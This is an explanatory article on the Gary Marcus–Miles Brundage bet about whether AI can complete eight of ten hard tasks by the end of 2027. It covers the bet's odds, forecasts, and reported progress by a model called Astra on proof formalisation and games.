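Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even on average, so Marcus could rationally have accepted the bet even if he thought Brundage would probably win. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Brundage's chance of winning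 at only 17%.

Tasks 7 to 9 require work that few people ever produce. Even if AI did all the other seven, Brundage would still need it to do one of these three. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post objected that such work is close to superintelligence and goes beyond what AGI requires.

If AI had a 90% chance of managing each of the seven easier tasks by the deadline and a 20% chance for each of the three hard ones, and the results were independent, its chance of managing at least eight would be only about 27%. The results probably aren't independent, since a model good enough to win a Pulitzer would also be likely to understand a film, but someone very optimistic about the easier tasks could still expect Brundage to lose.

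Marcus's short-term forecast about the tasks did well. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. On September 3, 2026, the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had done any of them. Three days later he thought Astra might be able to do one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

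The proof task looks closest to being achieved. According to AGI Society, Astra helped put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into a form a computer could check, though the task requires doing this for any proof in the literature. Astra also learned ARC Prize's games quickly, but they are much smaller than most commercial video games.

The tasks about films, novels and new games are the most relevant to abstraction, because they require a system to apply familiar ideas to a story or world that is new to it. If AI managed those three and four others but wrote no prizewinning book or screenplay and made no great discovery, Marcus would win the bet, even though AI could do every listed task that an ordinary educated person might be expected to do.
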